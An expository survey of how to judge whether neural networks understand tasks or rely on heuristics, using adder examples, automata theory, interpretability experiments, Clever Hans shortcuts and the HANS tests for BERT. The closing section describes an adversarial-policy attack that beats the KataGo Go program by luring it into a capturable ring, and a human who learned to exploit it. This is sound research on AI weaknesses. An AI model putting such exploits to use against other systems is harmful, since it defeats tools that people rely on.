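
### How the accounts judge three ways of adding

The accounts lead to different conclusions even about simple programs. The table applies them to programs that do random three-digit sums. None of the three works discusses these programs, so the conclusions in the table are inferences from the definitions.

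| System | Answering questions | Internal organisation | Internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete lookup table | Understands | No principled understanding | No understanding, because it memorises |
| Shortcut adder | Depends on the scoring | Only of a smaller class of sums | Partial understanding |
| Column addition | Understands | Principled understanding | Understands |

Leyton-Brown and Shoham have no reason to deny that a complete lookup table understands its task, and they even accept looking something up in a precise table as a possible explanation. The disagreement does not arise for twenty-digit sums, because no physical system could hold a complete table of them.

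The shortcut adder gets 91% of three-digit sums right, above the passing grade of 0.7. But if every wrong sum scores 0, 9% of its answers count as ridiculous, which is 90 times the limit of 0.001. The adder may pass if answering 303 instead of 403 earns some credit for the two correct digits. The errorless version answers 81% of sums, which is enough for the passing grade, so it passes as long as "don't know" scores anything above 0.

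For principled understanding, a circuit has to be correct on a whole class of inputs. The shortcut adder doesn't meet this requirement for addition as a whole, but it does for sums where no column except the units adds up to 9. Beckmann and Queloz don't say how to choose the class, and almost any heuristic would qualify if the class were narrow enough.

Freeborn's robustness check can expose the shortcut even if nobody knows the right answer. Moving 3 from one number to the other turns 147 + 256 into 150 + 253, which must have the same sum. Column addition gives 403 both times, but the shortcut adder gives 303 and then 403. But swapping the two numbers never changes the shortcut adder's answer, so a tester who tried only that would miss the fault. The complete table is always right, so it passes every check of this kind and fails only on compression.

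Freeborn would probably credit the shortcut adder with partial understanding, as he does language models whose arithmetic rules work only on some inputs. The adder gets most carries right without storing answers to whole sums. He takes a harsher view of an image classifier that relies on a picture's background, which has also compressed its training data, but into a pattern that has little to do with what makes the answer right.

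### Fractured understanding

Freeborn thinks deep networks often meet his four conditions but rarely come close to the scientific ideal of deriving many facts from a few principles. He calls this the fractured understanding hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, a network's knowledge tends to be a patchwork of pieces that each work in some region of the inputs. A small change that shouldn't matter can move an input from one region to another and change the answer. The network's internal variables also tend not to match the natural variables of the subject, and several may be mixed together in the same neurons.

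Freeborn gives three reasons to expect this. Large networks are flexible enough to fit data with a patchwork. Training proceeds by small local improvements, so it may find a patchwork first. Once the loss is low, there is little pressure to reorganise. These reasons are plausible, but they don't show how common fractured understanding is. Freeborn accepts that some networks find unified solutions, particularly if training penalises complexity.

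Being fractured is different from being wrong. A complete table of sums is as fractured as possible, since we can't learn anything about the other entries by checking one, but it contains no errors. The shortcut adder applies one rule to every column and still gets many sums wrong.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest demonstration that two systems can behave identically and differ in this way. It used networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture came from a small network that took a pixel's position and its distance from the centre and returned a colour. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and picked the ones they liked as parents of the next generation, without needing a goal in mind. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

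Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a second network of the same shape in the ordinary way, starting from random parameters, until it reproduced the skull almost perfectly. Since the only input is a position, they could draw each neuron's activity over all inputs as a picture and compare the two networks neuron by neuron.

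In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show a disorderly patchwork that becomes symmetric only at the output. When the researchers varied single parameters, the skull in the bred network's picture could open its mouth or wink, while the trained network's picture became distorted and usually lost its symmetry. They found the same contrast for two other pictures.

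The adders differ in a similar way. A programmer can convert column addition to base eight by replacing the number 10 with 8, but converting the table would require rewriting 215,488 of the 262,144 entries that use only the digits 0 to 7. Kumar and colleagues argue that a network's internal organisation matters in this way because it affects how easily the network can learn or produce something new.

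The experiment shows that networks can behave identically on every input and still have very different internals. It provides much less evidence about large models. Each network learned a single picture, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation, but they hadn't tried this. The experiment also doesn't show that ordinary training caused the difference, because the bred networks also grew gradually and people chose among them. In an earlier study that they cite, the same breeding algorithm with a fixed target picture produced larger networks than the originals, so a fixed target may matter more than the training method.

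Kumar and colleagues' evidence about language models is mostly indirect. GPT-3 gave the correct total for 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. They admit this could mean either that GPT-4 had learned one way of counting or that its separate ways of counting covered more cases.

### Do heuristics rule out understanding?

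People use heuristics too, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that simple rules can match or beat complex calculation in the right environment. In one of his favourite examples, a fielder can get to where a ball will land without estimating its path, by running so that the angle of their gaze at the ball stays constant.

Freeborn thinks a person who can catch a ball has a tacit model of how balls move, and he expects this model to fail on the moon. If fielders follow the gaze rule, they may not have such a model. The rule could also work on the moon, because it doesn't depend on the strength of gravity. A heuristic can sometimes work better in new conditions than a model fitted to familiar ones.

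Much human understanding is piecemeal, as Freeborn accepts, so anyone who takes a network's use of heuristics as proof that it doesn't understand must often say the same of people. In some cases that conclusion may be right. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for skills that work for reasons their owner doesn't grasp. Honeybees that have found food dance to show its direction and distance, and other bees in effect average several dances. Freeborn treats this as a tacit spatial model spread across the colony, but someone could equally call it competence without comprehension. The disagreement is partly about words and partly about whether the skill extends beyond the job that shaped it. Dennett also thought that comprehension comes in degrees and is built out of competences, so his distinction doesn't supply a sharp line.

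A procedure can't be both a heuristic and an algorithm for the same task, but understanding can involve either, because it isn't a third type of procedure. The school method of addition is an algorithm over the whole sum, but it handles each column by looking up a memorised single-digit sum. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that mechanisms often contain smaller mechanisms, and that no one level of description is the true one. So finding heuristics among a network's parts doesn't settle what the network as a whole has learned.

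It may be more useful to ask whether a system can detect when its heuristics are reliable. The pupil who rounds 147 + 256 down to 390 knows that this estimate is good enough to reject 303 but not to choose between 403 and 404. The shortcut adder has no such ability, while the errorless version has a little, since it detects the columns where its rule could fail. A network might have a lot of this ability or none. Researchers could look for it by probing for a signal that a rule is about to fail, then changing that signal to see whether the network switches to another method.

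## When a collection of local rules amounts to an algorithm

A network could consist entirely of small, simple steps, as column addition does, and still be correct on every input. Researchers who look inside networks often find many simple rules, each concerned with a small part of the input. They disagree about what this shows, though theory can settle part of the disagreement.

### The claim that heuristics are all there is

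The online essay *The Heuristics Hypothesis* proposes that a bag of heuristics is "all there is" in a neural network and "all you need" for much more capable AI. The first claim is that researchers can usefully describe a network's computation as many simple functions, with later layers using the outputs of earlier ones. On this view, networks handle new inputs by combining their heuristics in new ways, and larger models are better mostly because they have learned more heuristics and more ways to combine them. The essay allows that language models may search or plan, but suggests that they do so using heuristics.

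The essay defines a heuristic as a function that is local, simple and interpretable. A function can meet this definition without ever being wrong. A check for whether two digits sum to 10 or more would qualify, so a network made only of such functions could still be exact. The essay also notes that almost any computation breaks down into a large enough bag of heuristics, which makes some versions of the hypothesis untestable.

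The essay considers another claim easier to test, namely that people will be able to understand the 1,000 to 1,000,000 pieces that might be at work on a single input. Simple pieces don't guarantee that people can understand how they work together. Very few people could work out what a computer does from a diagram of all its logic gates, even though each gate is easy to understand. The essay also warns that simple rules are easier to find than complex structures, so the evidence collected so far probably overstates how common simple rules are.

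### An exact adder made of local checks

Adding from right to left is slow for a computer chip, because each column has to wait for the carry from the one before. Fast adders work out all the carries at once. For three-digit numbers in base ten, such a circuit needs six checks:

- the units send a carry if they sum to 10 or more;
- the tens send a carry if they sum to 10 or more, or if they sum to 9 and the units sum to 10 or more;
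- the hundreds send a carry if they sum to 10 or more, or if they sum to 9 and the tens sum to 10 or more, or if the hundreds and tens both sum to 9 and the units sum to 10 or more.

All six checks can run at the same time. At most one check per column can succeed, because a column's sum can't be both 9 and at least 10, so the circuit can get each carry by adding up the results. In 147 + 256, the tens digits sum to 9 and the units digits to 13, so the tens column produces a carry and the hundreds digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

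Together the six checks are exact, but a researcher who found six neurons that respond to these patterns, with their outputs added together, might well report a bag of heuristics. The shortcut adder has only the three checks that look at a single column. Inspecting these one by one would not reveal a fault, since the exact adder has them too. The shortcut adder is wrong because it lacks the other three.

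### One program for every size

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so adding numbers of any length takes a family of circuits, one for each length. The circuits in a family need not have anything in common. Suppose the circuit for length n always answers yes if the nth computer program eventually stops running, and always answers no if it doesn't. Alan Turing proved that no program can work this out in every case. Yet this family of tiny circuits "solves" the problem, because each circuit can have its own answer built in.

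Complexity theorists exclude such families with a condition called uniformity. A family is uniform if a single program can print the circuit for any length n. The exact adders meet this condition. For each column, the program adds one check for that column and one for every column to its right. Each check tests whether the chosen column sums to 10 or more and every column to its left, up to and including the original one, sums to 9. This instruction generates 6 checks for three-digit numbers and 210 for twenty-digit numbers. It seems reasonable to say that the checks express an algorithm, even though no step-by-step procedure is visible in any of the circuits.

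A set of rules can be an algorithm even if each rule is local. It matters more whether one short description generates all the rules and whether those rules are correct on every input. The shortcut adder has a short description, "check each column by itself", but its rules are wrong on some inputs.

Applying this to a trained network takes some adjustment, because a network has a finite list of rules, and a program could always print a finite list by storing all of it. We can instead ask how much shorter a common description of the rules is than the list. If the rules for twenty columns all follow one template, a researcher who has read three of them can predict the rest, but if the rules are unrelated, the researcher has to investigate each one. People have debated this about a network that was trained on the board game Othello and contains many rules that each concern only a few squares.

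### Measuring description length

The minimum description length principle puts numbers on the idea of a short description. In the simple form given in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, the best hypothesis H for some data D is the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data with the hypothesis's help. A hypothesis that makes mistakes has a larger second term, because the description has to include corrections.

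For example, suppose we want to send someone the answers to some random three-digit sums, and they already have the questions. The answers run from 0 to 1,998, so a plain list takes about 11 bits per answer. We could send the shortcut adder instead. It gets 9% of the sums wrong, so we need about 0.44 bits per sum to mark which ones are wrong and 0.09 × 11 = 0.99 bits to correct them, or 1.43 in total. Column addition needs no corrections. If we assume, purely for illustration, that the shortcut program takes 200 bits and column addition takes 250, the totals are:

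| Number of sums | Plain list | Shortcut adder | Column addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 bits | 214 bits | 250 bits |
| 30 | 330 bits | 243 bits | 250 bits |
| 100 | 1,100 bits | 343 bits | 250 bits |

The list is shortest up to about 20 sums, the shortcut from there to about 35, and column addition after that. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) predict that neural networks change in a similar way as they get more data, switching from simple shortcuts to more complex features only when this shortens the corrections by more than it lengthens the description. In their experiments on partly artificial data, networks chose features in the same order as an ideal compressor. More data can also make complicated cues worth learning even though they are unreliable elsewhere, and in those cases limiting the data helps.

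An algorithm has a short description by definition, so compression is necessary, but it isn't sufficient, because the shortcut adder compresses the answers too. If the data contain only sums in which no column adds up to 9, the shortcut needs no corrections and remains 50 bits shorter than column addition however many sums we send. A learner that minimised description length perfectly would then choose the shortcut. Freeborn counts a pattern as real if its description compresses the data and supports predictions clearly better than chance. The shortcut adder meets both conditions, so a pattern can be real by this definition without solving the whole task.

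L(H) also depends on the language of the description. According to *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025), the shortest totals under any two codes that can express every computable regularity differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. This constant matters little for very large datasets, but it could easily outweigh the 50 bits in the example. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) explains that for real networks, someone also has to decide how precisely to write down each parameter, and that this choice changes the balance between the two terms. So researchers can rarely show that a network's rules have no short description, and can at most say that nobody has found one.

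### Replacing many steps with a few layers

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, usually far fewer than the number of tokens it reads, which seems to rule out algorithms that go through the input one step at a time. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) worked out what such a network can still compute exactly.

A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states that reads one symbol at a time. Its new state depends only on the old state and the symbol:

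q_t = δ(q_(t−1), σ_t),

where q_t is the state after t symbols, σ_t is the symbol at step t, and δ is the table of transitions. A light switch is an automaton with two states, on and off, and two symbols, "flip" and "leave". The obvious way to find the state after T symbols takes T steps. Liu and colleagues use "shortcut" for a network that gets every state right with a depth that grows more slowly than T. Such a network is exact, so its method is nothing like the shortcut adder's, and "shallow solution" is a clearer name for it here.

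Their first theorem is that every finite automaton has a shallow solution whose depth grows only with the logarithm of T. The network combines the effects of neighbouring symbols instead of following the state. Two flips in a row, for example, have the same effect as "leave". Merging 100 symbols in pairs gives 50 combined effects, then 25, and after seven rounds a single effect for the whole sequence.

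Many automata have even shallower solutions, with a depth that doesn't depend on T. A single layer is enough for the light switch, because attention can count the flips at all positions at once and an MLP can then determine whether the count is odd. Two layers are enough for a counter that moves left and right between two walls. The network finds the last time the counter hit a wall and ignores everything before it.

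Liu and colleagues prove that constant-depth solutions exist for all "solvable" automata, which are those that break down into simple counters and memories. Tracking the order of five shuffled objects is outside this class, and has no constant-depth solution of reasonable size unless two circuit classes that most researchers believe to be different are the same. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides such tasks into finer algebraic types to connect each type with the architectures that can solve it.

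These theorems establish which solutions exist, but not which ones training finds. Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. The networks saw at most a few million of the more than 10^30 possible sequences, so memorisation could not explain high accuracy on new ones. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy at some depth. Tracking nested brackets took one layer, and tracking five shuffled objects took 13. Four shuffled objects also took 13, although they belong to the solvable class, so the theory is only a rough guide to the depth needed in training. Typical runs were often much worse than the best ones.

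### Why the learned versions break

The same kind of network did badly on unfamiliar inputs. Liu and colleagues trained networks on the light-switch task with sequences of 40 symbols, each equally likely to be "flip" or "leave". Accuracy fell sharply when flips were rarer or more common in the test, and it also fell on sequences longer than 40 symbols. A recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal state, stayed at 100% accuracy in all these tests.

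Their explanation is that the transformer counts the flips and then uses memorised facts about which counts are odd. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the full training sequences contain under 10 or over 30 flips, so training provides few examples of whether, say, 35 is odd. Consistent with this, accuracy was lower on sequences with unusual counts. The networks did worst on low counts, even though these are common near the start of every sequence. Liu and colleagues suggest that the networks had linked each count to the positions where it usually occurs. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training improved performance on low counts a lot.

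Uniformity helps to explain what went wrong. A transformer applies the same parameters at every position, which gives its circuits a kind of uniformity, so the counting can work everywhere. But the step from the count to "odd" or "even" is a small lookup table. A person can generate that table for any length from the rule that odd and even alternate. Training doesn't supply this rule and corrects only the entries that the training data use. The network therefore combines an exact method for counting with an incomplete table for parity, and the result is a heuristic.

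The transformer stayed accurate on unusual and longer sequences once Liu and colleagues trained it to write down the state after every symbol and biased its attention towards recent tokens. Writing down the states did not by itself help with longer sequences, presumably because the network could still count without using the states it had written. This method is slower than the shallow solution because the network takes one step per symbol.

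### Two ways to track a shuffle

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) examined the internals of language models to see which method the models had learned for a similar task. They trained the models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, and the models had to give the order of the objects after each rearrangement. Most were versions of Pythia and GPT-2, two families of small language models.

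Li and colleagues first listed four methods that a transformer might use and worked out what probes and activation patching should show for each. They found no evidence of step-by-step simulation, or of a method that computes the whole answer in a fixed number of layers. Every model they examined closely fitted one of the other two:

- The associative method merges neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, as in the logarithmic solution of Liu and colleagues.
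- The parity-associative method first works out whether the total number of swaps is even or odd, which rules out half of the possible orders. It then finds the rest of the answer by merging.

In the patching experiments, Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, then restored the model's original activations for the first part of the sequence, one layer at a time. In models that used the associative method, they had to restore a part roughly twice as long at each successive layer to recover the original answer, as expected if the model merges rearrangements in pairs. The parity-associative models also had a middle region where restoring the activations partly recovered the answer but left the parity wrong.

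Probes gave matching results. In parity-associative models of three objects, a probe at about the second layer gave the correct order a probability of one third, as expected if the model represents only the parity at that point, because each parity covers three of the six possible orders. These models also had attention heads that attended mainly to rearrangements with odd parity, which the associative models lacked.

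Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the length of their training sequences and then got much worse. The associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the others. The parity-associative models still got the parity right at lengths where they got the full answer wrong. Li and colleagues call parity a heuristic, but unlike a typical heuristic it is never wrong, though it gives only part of the answer. The weak point seems to be how these models work out the rest of the answer, a method Li and colleagues describe as brittle and possibly based on memorised cases.

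Models with the same design and data could learn different methods just because the data came in a different order. Model size made little difference. Pythia models usually learned the associative method if they had already trained on ordinary text and the parity-associative method otherwise, while GPT-2 models were about evenly split. Training on parity first reliably led Pythia models to the parity-associative method. So, at least on this task, we can't tell what a network has learned from its architecture and training data alone.

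Li and colleagues say that failing their tests would rule out the method in question, but a model that passed might be doing something more complicated. They also leave open whether language models use either method to keep track of situations in ordinary text.

### What an experiment can certify

A finite number of experiments can't rule out every alternative mechanism, so it helps to know which claims experiments can establish and how many experiments that takes. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) answers this for claims that some quantity inside the network is above a threshold. An experimenter repeatedly intervenes on the network, records what happens, and may at some point certify the claim. The highest acceptable probability of certifying a false claim is α.

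The other symbol, D*, measures how much each intervention reveals, on average, about whether the claim is true. It compares the actual mechanism θ with the alternatives θ′ for which the claim is false:

D*(θ) = max over w, min over θ′, of Σ_a w_a × KL(P_θ^a ‖ P_θ′^a).

Here a is a type of intervention, w_a is the share of trials that use it, and P_θ^a gives the probabilities of its outcomes under θ. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence that one outcome provides for θ over θ′. D* is the evidence per trial against the alternative that is hardest to rule out, when the experimenter uses the best mix of interventions.

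If D* is above zero, a procedure that is sure to certify the claim eventually needs at least

log(1/α) / D*

interventions on average. For α = 0.05, log(1/α) is about 3. The experimenter therefore needs at least 30 interventions if D* is 0.1 and 3,000 if it is 0.001. If D* is zero, no number of interventions is enough. This is the situation of someone who wants to certify that a program uses column addition and not a complete table but can only ask it for sums. The two give the same output on every input, so the answers carry no evidence about which one it is.

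He and colleagues construct a less obvious example by comparing a small recurrent network with a chain of units that pass a signal in one direction. At a chosen delay, both have exactly the same relation between input and output, but only the recurrent network has parts that influence one another as a whole. Experiments that set the input and read the output at that delay cannot tell the two apart (D* = 0). Recording one unit in the middle distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

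He and colleagues also trained 30 recurrent networks to say whether the number of 1s so far in a six-digit binary sequence was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find the circuit in each network, they replaced the activity of some of its six internal units with the activity those units had on another sequence, then checked whether the network gave the answer for that other sequence. They defined circuit size as the smallest number of units for which this worked more than 90% of the time. Ten networks had two-unit circuits, 19 had three-unit circuits and one had a four-unit circuit.

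This is clear evidence that accuracy doesn't determine the circuit, since the networks could be tested on all 64 such sequences. But it doesn't show that some networks learned parity and others learned heuristics, because a larger circuit may spread the same information over more units, and circuit size also depends on the 90% threshold.

The method also works on larger models. In seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues tested 223 claims of the form "at most k attention heads are enough to carry the answer", and certified 220 of them with between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. To certify such a claim, the experimenter needs to find only one set of heads that works. Showing that no smaller set works takes many more interventions, because the experimenter has to rule out every smaller set. Ruling out all single heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions,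 and ruling out all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. By the same logic, showing that a network contains a circuit for carrying is far easier than showing that nothing else in the network ever determines the answer.

### Short proofs of accuracy

For very small networks, researchers can sometimes prove how accurate the network is. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) did this for 151 one-layer transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy. They give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copy whatever they attend to.

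There are 64^4, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can prove a network's accuracy by trying them all. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs that use knowledge of how the network works. One uses the network's division into separate paths to show that if the network is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers in each, it must also be right on the more complicated sequences related to them. The table gives rounded averages over the 151 networks. The last column is the number of free quantities that each proof leaves unexplained.

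| Proof | Computer operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Use the separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also use how attention and copying work | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

Shorter proofs need more understanding of the network. Gross and colleagues propose measuring how good an explanation is by the length of the proof and the accuracy it guarantees. When they left out a step that relies on knowing that some components hardly vary, the guaranteed accuracy in the last row fell to 34.9% and the proof got no shorter.

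A network can be accurate even when the guarantee is weak, because a proof has to assume the worst about anything it doesn't explain. Each network contains small irregularities that look like noise and do almost no harm in practice, but the proof must allow for them all adding up in the most damaging way. In some of the shortest proofs this made the guarantee worthless, even for such a tiny network. Gross and colleagues expect the problem to get worse with more layers, and suggest that arguments about typical noise might have to replace strict proofs.

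Proof length measures how well researchers understand the network, which is different from how well the network understands its task. The formula for p(n) in the first section is a compact proof of the shortcut adder's accuracy, and we understand that adder completely even though it can't add. Conversely, a network might add perfectly using redundant and noisy parts that nobody can summarise, so the only available proof is to try every input. A short proof that a network is always right on twenty-digit sums would be evidence of both kinds of understanding, because nobody could try all such sums and the proof would have to rely on something in the network that makes the answers right.

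## Behavioural tests that separate a shortcut from the task

Short proofs of accuracy exist only for very small networks, so researchers who study larger ones depend heavily on the answers. They learn most from questions on which a heuristic and the task disagree. The method has three steps:

1. Name a heuristic that would explain the network's successes.
2. Build inputs on which this heuristic and the task give different answers.
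3. See which answer the network gives.

For the shortcut adder, these inputs are sums such as 147 + 256. A network that answers 303 is very probably using the shortcut, since few other procedures would produce that number. An answer of 417 would count against both the shortcut and the algorithm.

A test like this can refute an algorithm more easily than it can confirm one. A network that keeps getting these sums wrong isn't using column addition on them. If it gets them right, the tester has ruled out only the shortcut they had in mind. For example, an adder that checks two columns to the right instead of one gets 147 + 256 right, but on 447 + 556 it loses the final carry and returns 3 instead of 1,003. It still scores 90% on random three-digit sums of the kind that always defeats the one-column adder.

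### Clever Hans and the horse classifier

Researchers often name this problem after Hans, a horse who was famous around 1900 for apparently understanding questions and doing arithmetic. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), he relied on the questioners' subtle facial expressions and couldn't answer when he couldn't see a face. Hiding the face removes the cue without changing the question, so it tests whether Hans understood the question or was reading the face.

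A shortcut is a heuristic that relies on something that accompanies the right answer but doesn't make it right. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes one in a program that recognised objects in photographs. The paper compares two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 pictures. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older method without a neural network. Both had excellent test accuracy on categories such as "horse".

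To see what each classifier relied on, the researchers worked backwards from its output f(x) and gave every pixel p a relevance score R_p, so that the scores add up to the output:

Σ_p R_p = f(x).

The highest scores were on the horse and rider for the neural network, but mostly on a small source tag in the lower left corner for the Fisher-vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag like this. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the pictures came from an automatic search of the photo site Flickr, where horse pictures very often had a copyright mark. The organisers and entrants of the competition that used these pictures did not notice the tags for many years.

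Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of some pictures, which made the Fisher-vector classifier much less likely to answer "horse" but hardly affected the neural network. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher-vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The Ferrari test is better evidence, because cutting something out of a picture might change a classifier's answer for other reasons.

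The neural network passed this test, but it used another shortcut that a tester who knew only about the tags would have missed. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the edges of the others. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network relied on it. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. The researchers overlooked this when they inspected the relevance maps by eye, and found it only when a program sorted the maps into groups.

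Neural networks can also learn to respond to the tag. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), a network trained to distinguish the horse pictures from ordinary ones responded to the tags, and also to bars, grids and fences. The paper points out that training gives a network no signal that such features will be useless later.

In their 2019 preprint, Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that the Fisher-vector classifier doesn't truly understand the concept of a horse. This seems fair, but the classifier didn't rely on tags alone. The program that sorted the maps found four strategies for "horse". Two relied on the tag, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and one on the horse and rider.

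### Sentence pairs that share their words

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, used the method on language. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first. For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor". A network could get this right by working out who paid whom, or just by checking that every word of the second sentence appears in the first. McCoy and colleagues tested for three such heuristics:

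| Heuristic | It answers "follows" if the second sentence | A pair it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | uses only words from the first | The doctor visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctor |
| Subsequence | is an unbroken string of words from the first | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced |
| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept |

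Few of the 392,702 sentence pairs in MNLI, the usual training set, would teach a network not to rely on the word-overlap heuristic. The heuristic applied to 2,419 pairs and was right on 2,158 (89%). The 261 it got wrong are about one in 1,500 of all the training pairs. At that rate, the heuristic would fail on only six or seven pairs in a standard test of 9,815, so using it would lower a network's score by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

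McCoy and colleagues therefore built a test set called HANS, with 30,000 pairs made from 30 templates. The heuristics give the right answer for only half of the pairs. The researchers chose words that made every sentence plausible, so that a network couldn't reject a pair just because it described something absurd. When an example depended on a verb's grammar, they used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the training data in each construction they needed.

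They tested four models, including BERT, which was then among the best. All four were nearly always right when the heuristics gave the right answer, but in most cases they scored below 10% when the heuristics gave the wrong one. BERT got 84% on the standard test and 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object. Guessing would have given about 50%, so scores this low suggest that the models were following the heuristics.

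BERT did not always follow the heuristics. It correctly rejected 49% of pairs like the one with the sleeping artist, and 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist → The actor saw the doctor".

### Competence and performance

Failing a test doesn't always mean lacking the ability. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what someone knows, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. A tired person who knows how to add may still get a sum wrong. Likewise, a network might fail because a test is too long or oddly worded. The results on HANS help to assess whether a failure has this kind of cause.

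People find HANS difficult too. Crowd workers got 76% of a sample right, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, though three linguists got 97% on HANS. Some of the pairs resemble sentences known to mislead readers. For example, after reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some people wrongly say that Jerry played the violin.

But the crowd workers were about equally accurate when the second sentence followed from the first (75%) and when it didn't (77%). Carelessness or fatigue would produce roughly this pattern. The models' errors were nearly all of one kind, as the heuristics predict, so a general limit on performance doesn't explain them well.

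BERT probably had some of the knowledge it needed. Earlier work had found that it was good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues think that training on MNLI hadn't made clear how to use this knowledge for inference. They retrained the models with 30,000 extra pairs built like those in HANS, equal to about 8% of the original training data. The models then did very well on HANS, except for one whose design ignores word order.

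This second result shows that most of the models could learn to do better, but it is weak evidence that they had learned grammar, because their training used the same templates as the test. When the researchers left some templates out of the training, BERT handled new sentences that began with words like "certainly" and "probably", but it scored 0% on passive sentences that did imply the second sentence. The training data still contained many passive sentences that didn't, so BERT had probably replaced one heuristic with another.

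### A hundred copies of one model

A heuristic that one trained network uses may be missing from another with the same design. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. All the runs started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting parameters of the final classifier.

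On the standard test the copies were almost interchangeable. Any two gave the same answer to 93.1% of the pairs on average. On HANS pairs that mislead the word-overlap heuristic, they were very different:

| Test | Lowest copy | Average | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Extra phrase, as in "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
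| Passive, as in "The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers" | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Every copy got at least 93% on word-overlap pairs where the second sentence does follow from the first, so the better copies weren't just rejecting everything. But even the best copies failed on passives. A copy that could work out who did what to whom should have handled passives too, so the best copies had probably learned a somewhat better set of heuristics.

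*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of the same 100 copies. The copies that did well on the word-overlap pairs occupy a different region of parameter space from those that did badly, and the networks between the two regions fit the data worse. The copies had therefore learned different solutions, much as the shuffle-tracking models of Li and colleagues did.

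BERT is long out of date, and its scores are not evidence about current models. The experiment is still a good reason to test several copies of a model before drawing conclusions about its design.

### Circular groups in Go

The tests on sentences depended on someone guessing the heuristic first. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) instead trained a second program, an adversary, to search for weaknesses. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, played far better than any human. The adversary trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network when planning its moves.

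One adversary trained to beat the Go program KataGo won by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game. Adding a simple rule about passing stopped this completely. A later adversary learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which the adversary then captured. For most of the game KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

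KataGo chooses its moves by searching ahead, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. Even a huge amount of search didn't make it safe:

| Visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a fast home computer, so too little search time is not a good explanation for the losses. The adversary is not a better Go player either, since it loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, normally a hopeless handicap. The weakness must extend beyond a few positions, since a person can learn it and exploit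 it in new games.

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Large rings are rare in normal play, so years of ordinary games were unlikely to reveal it.

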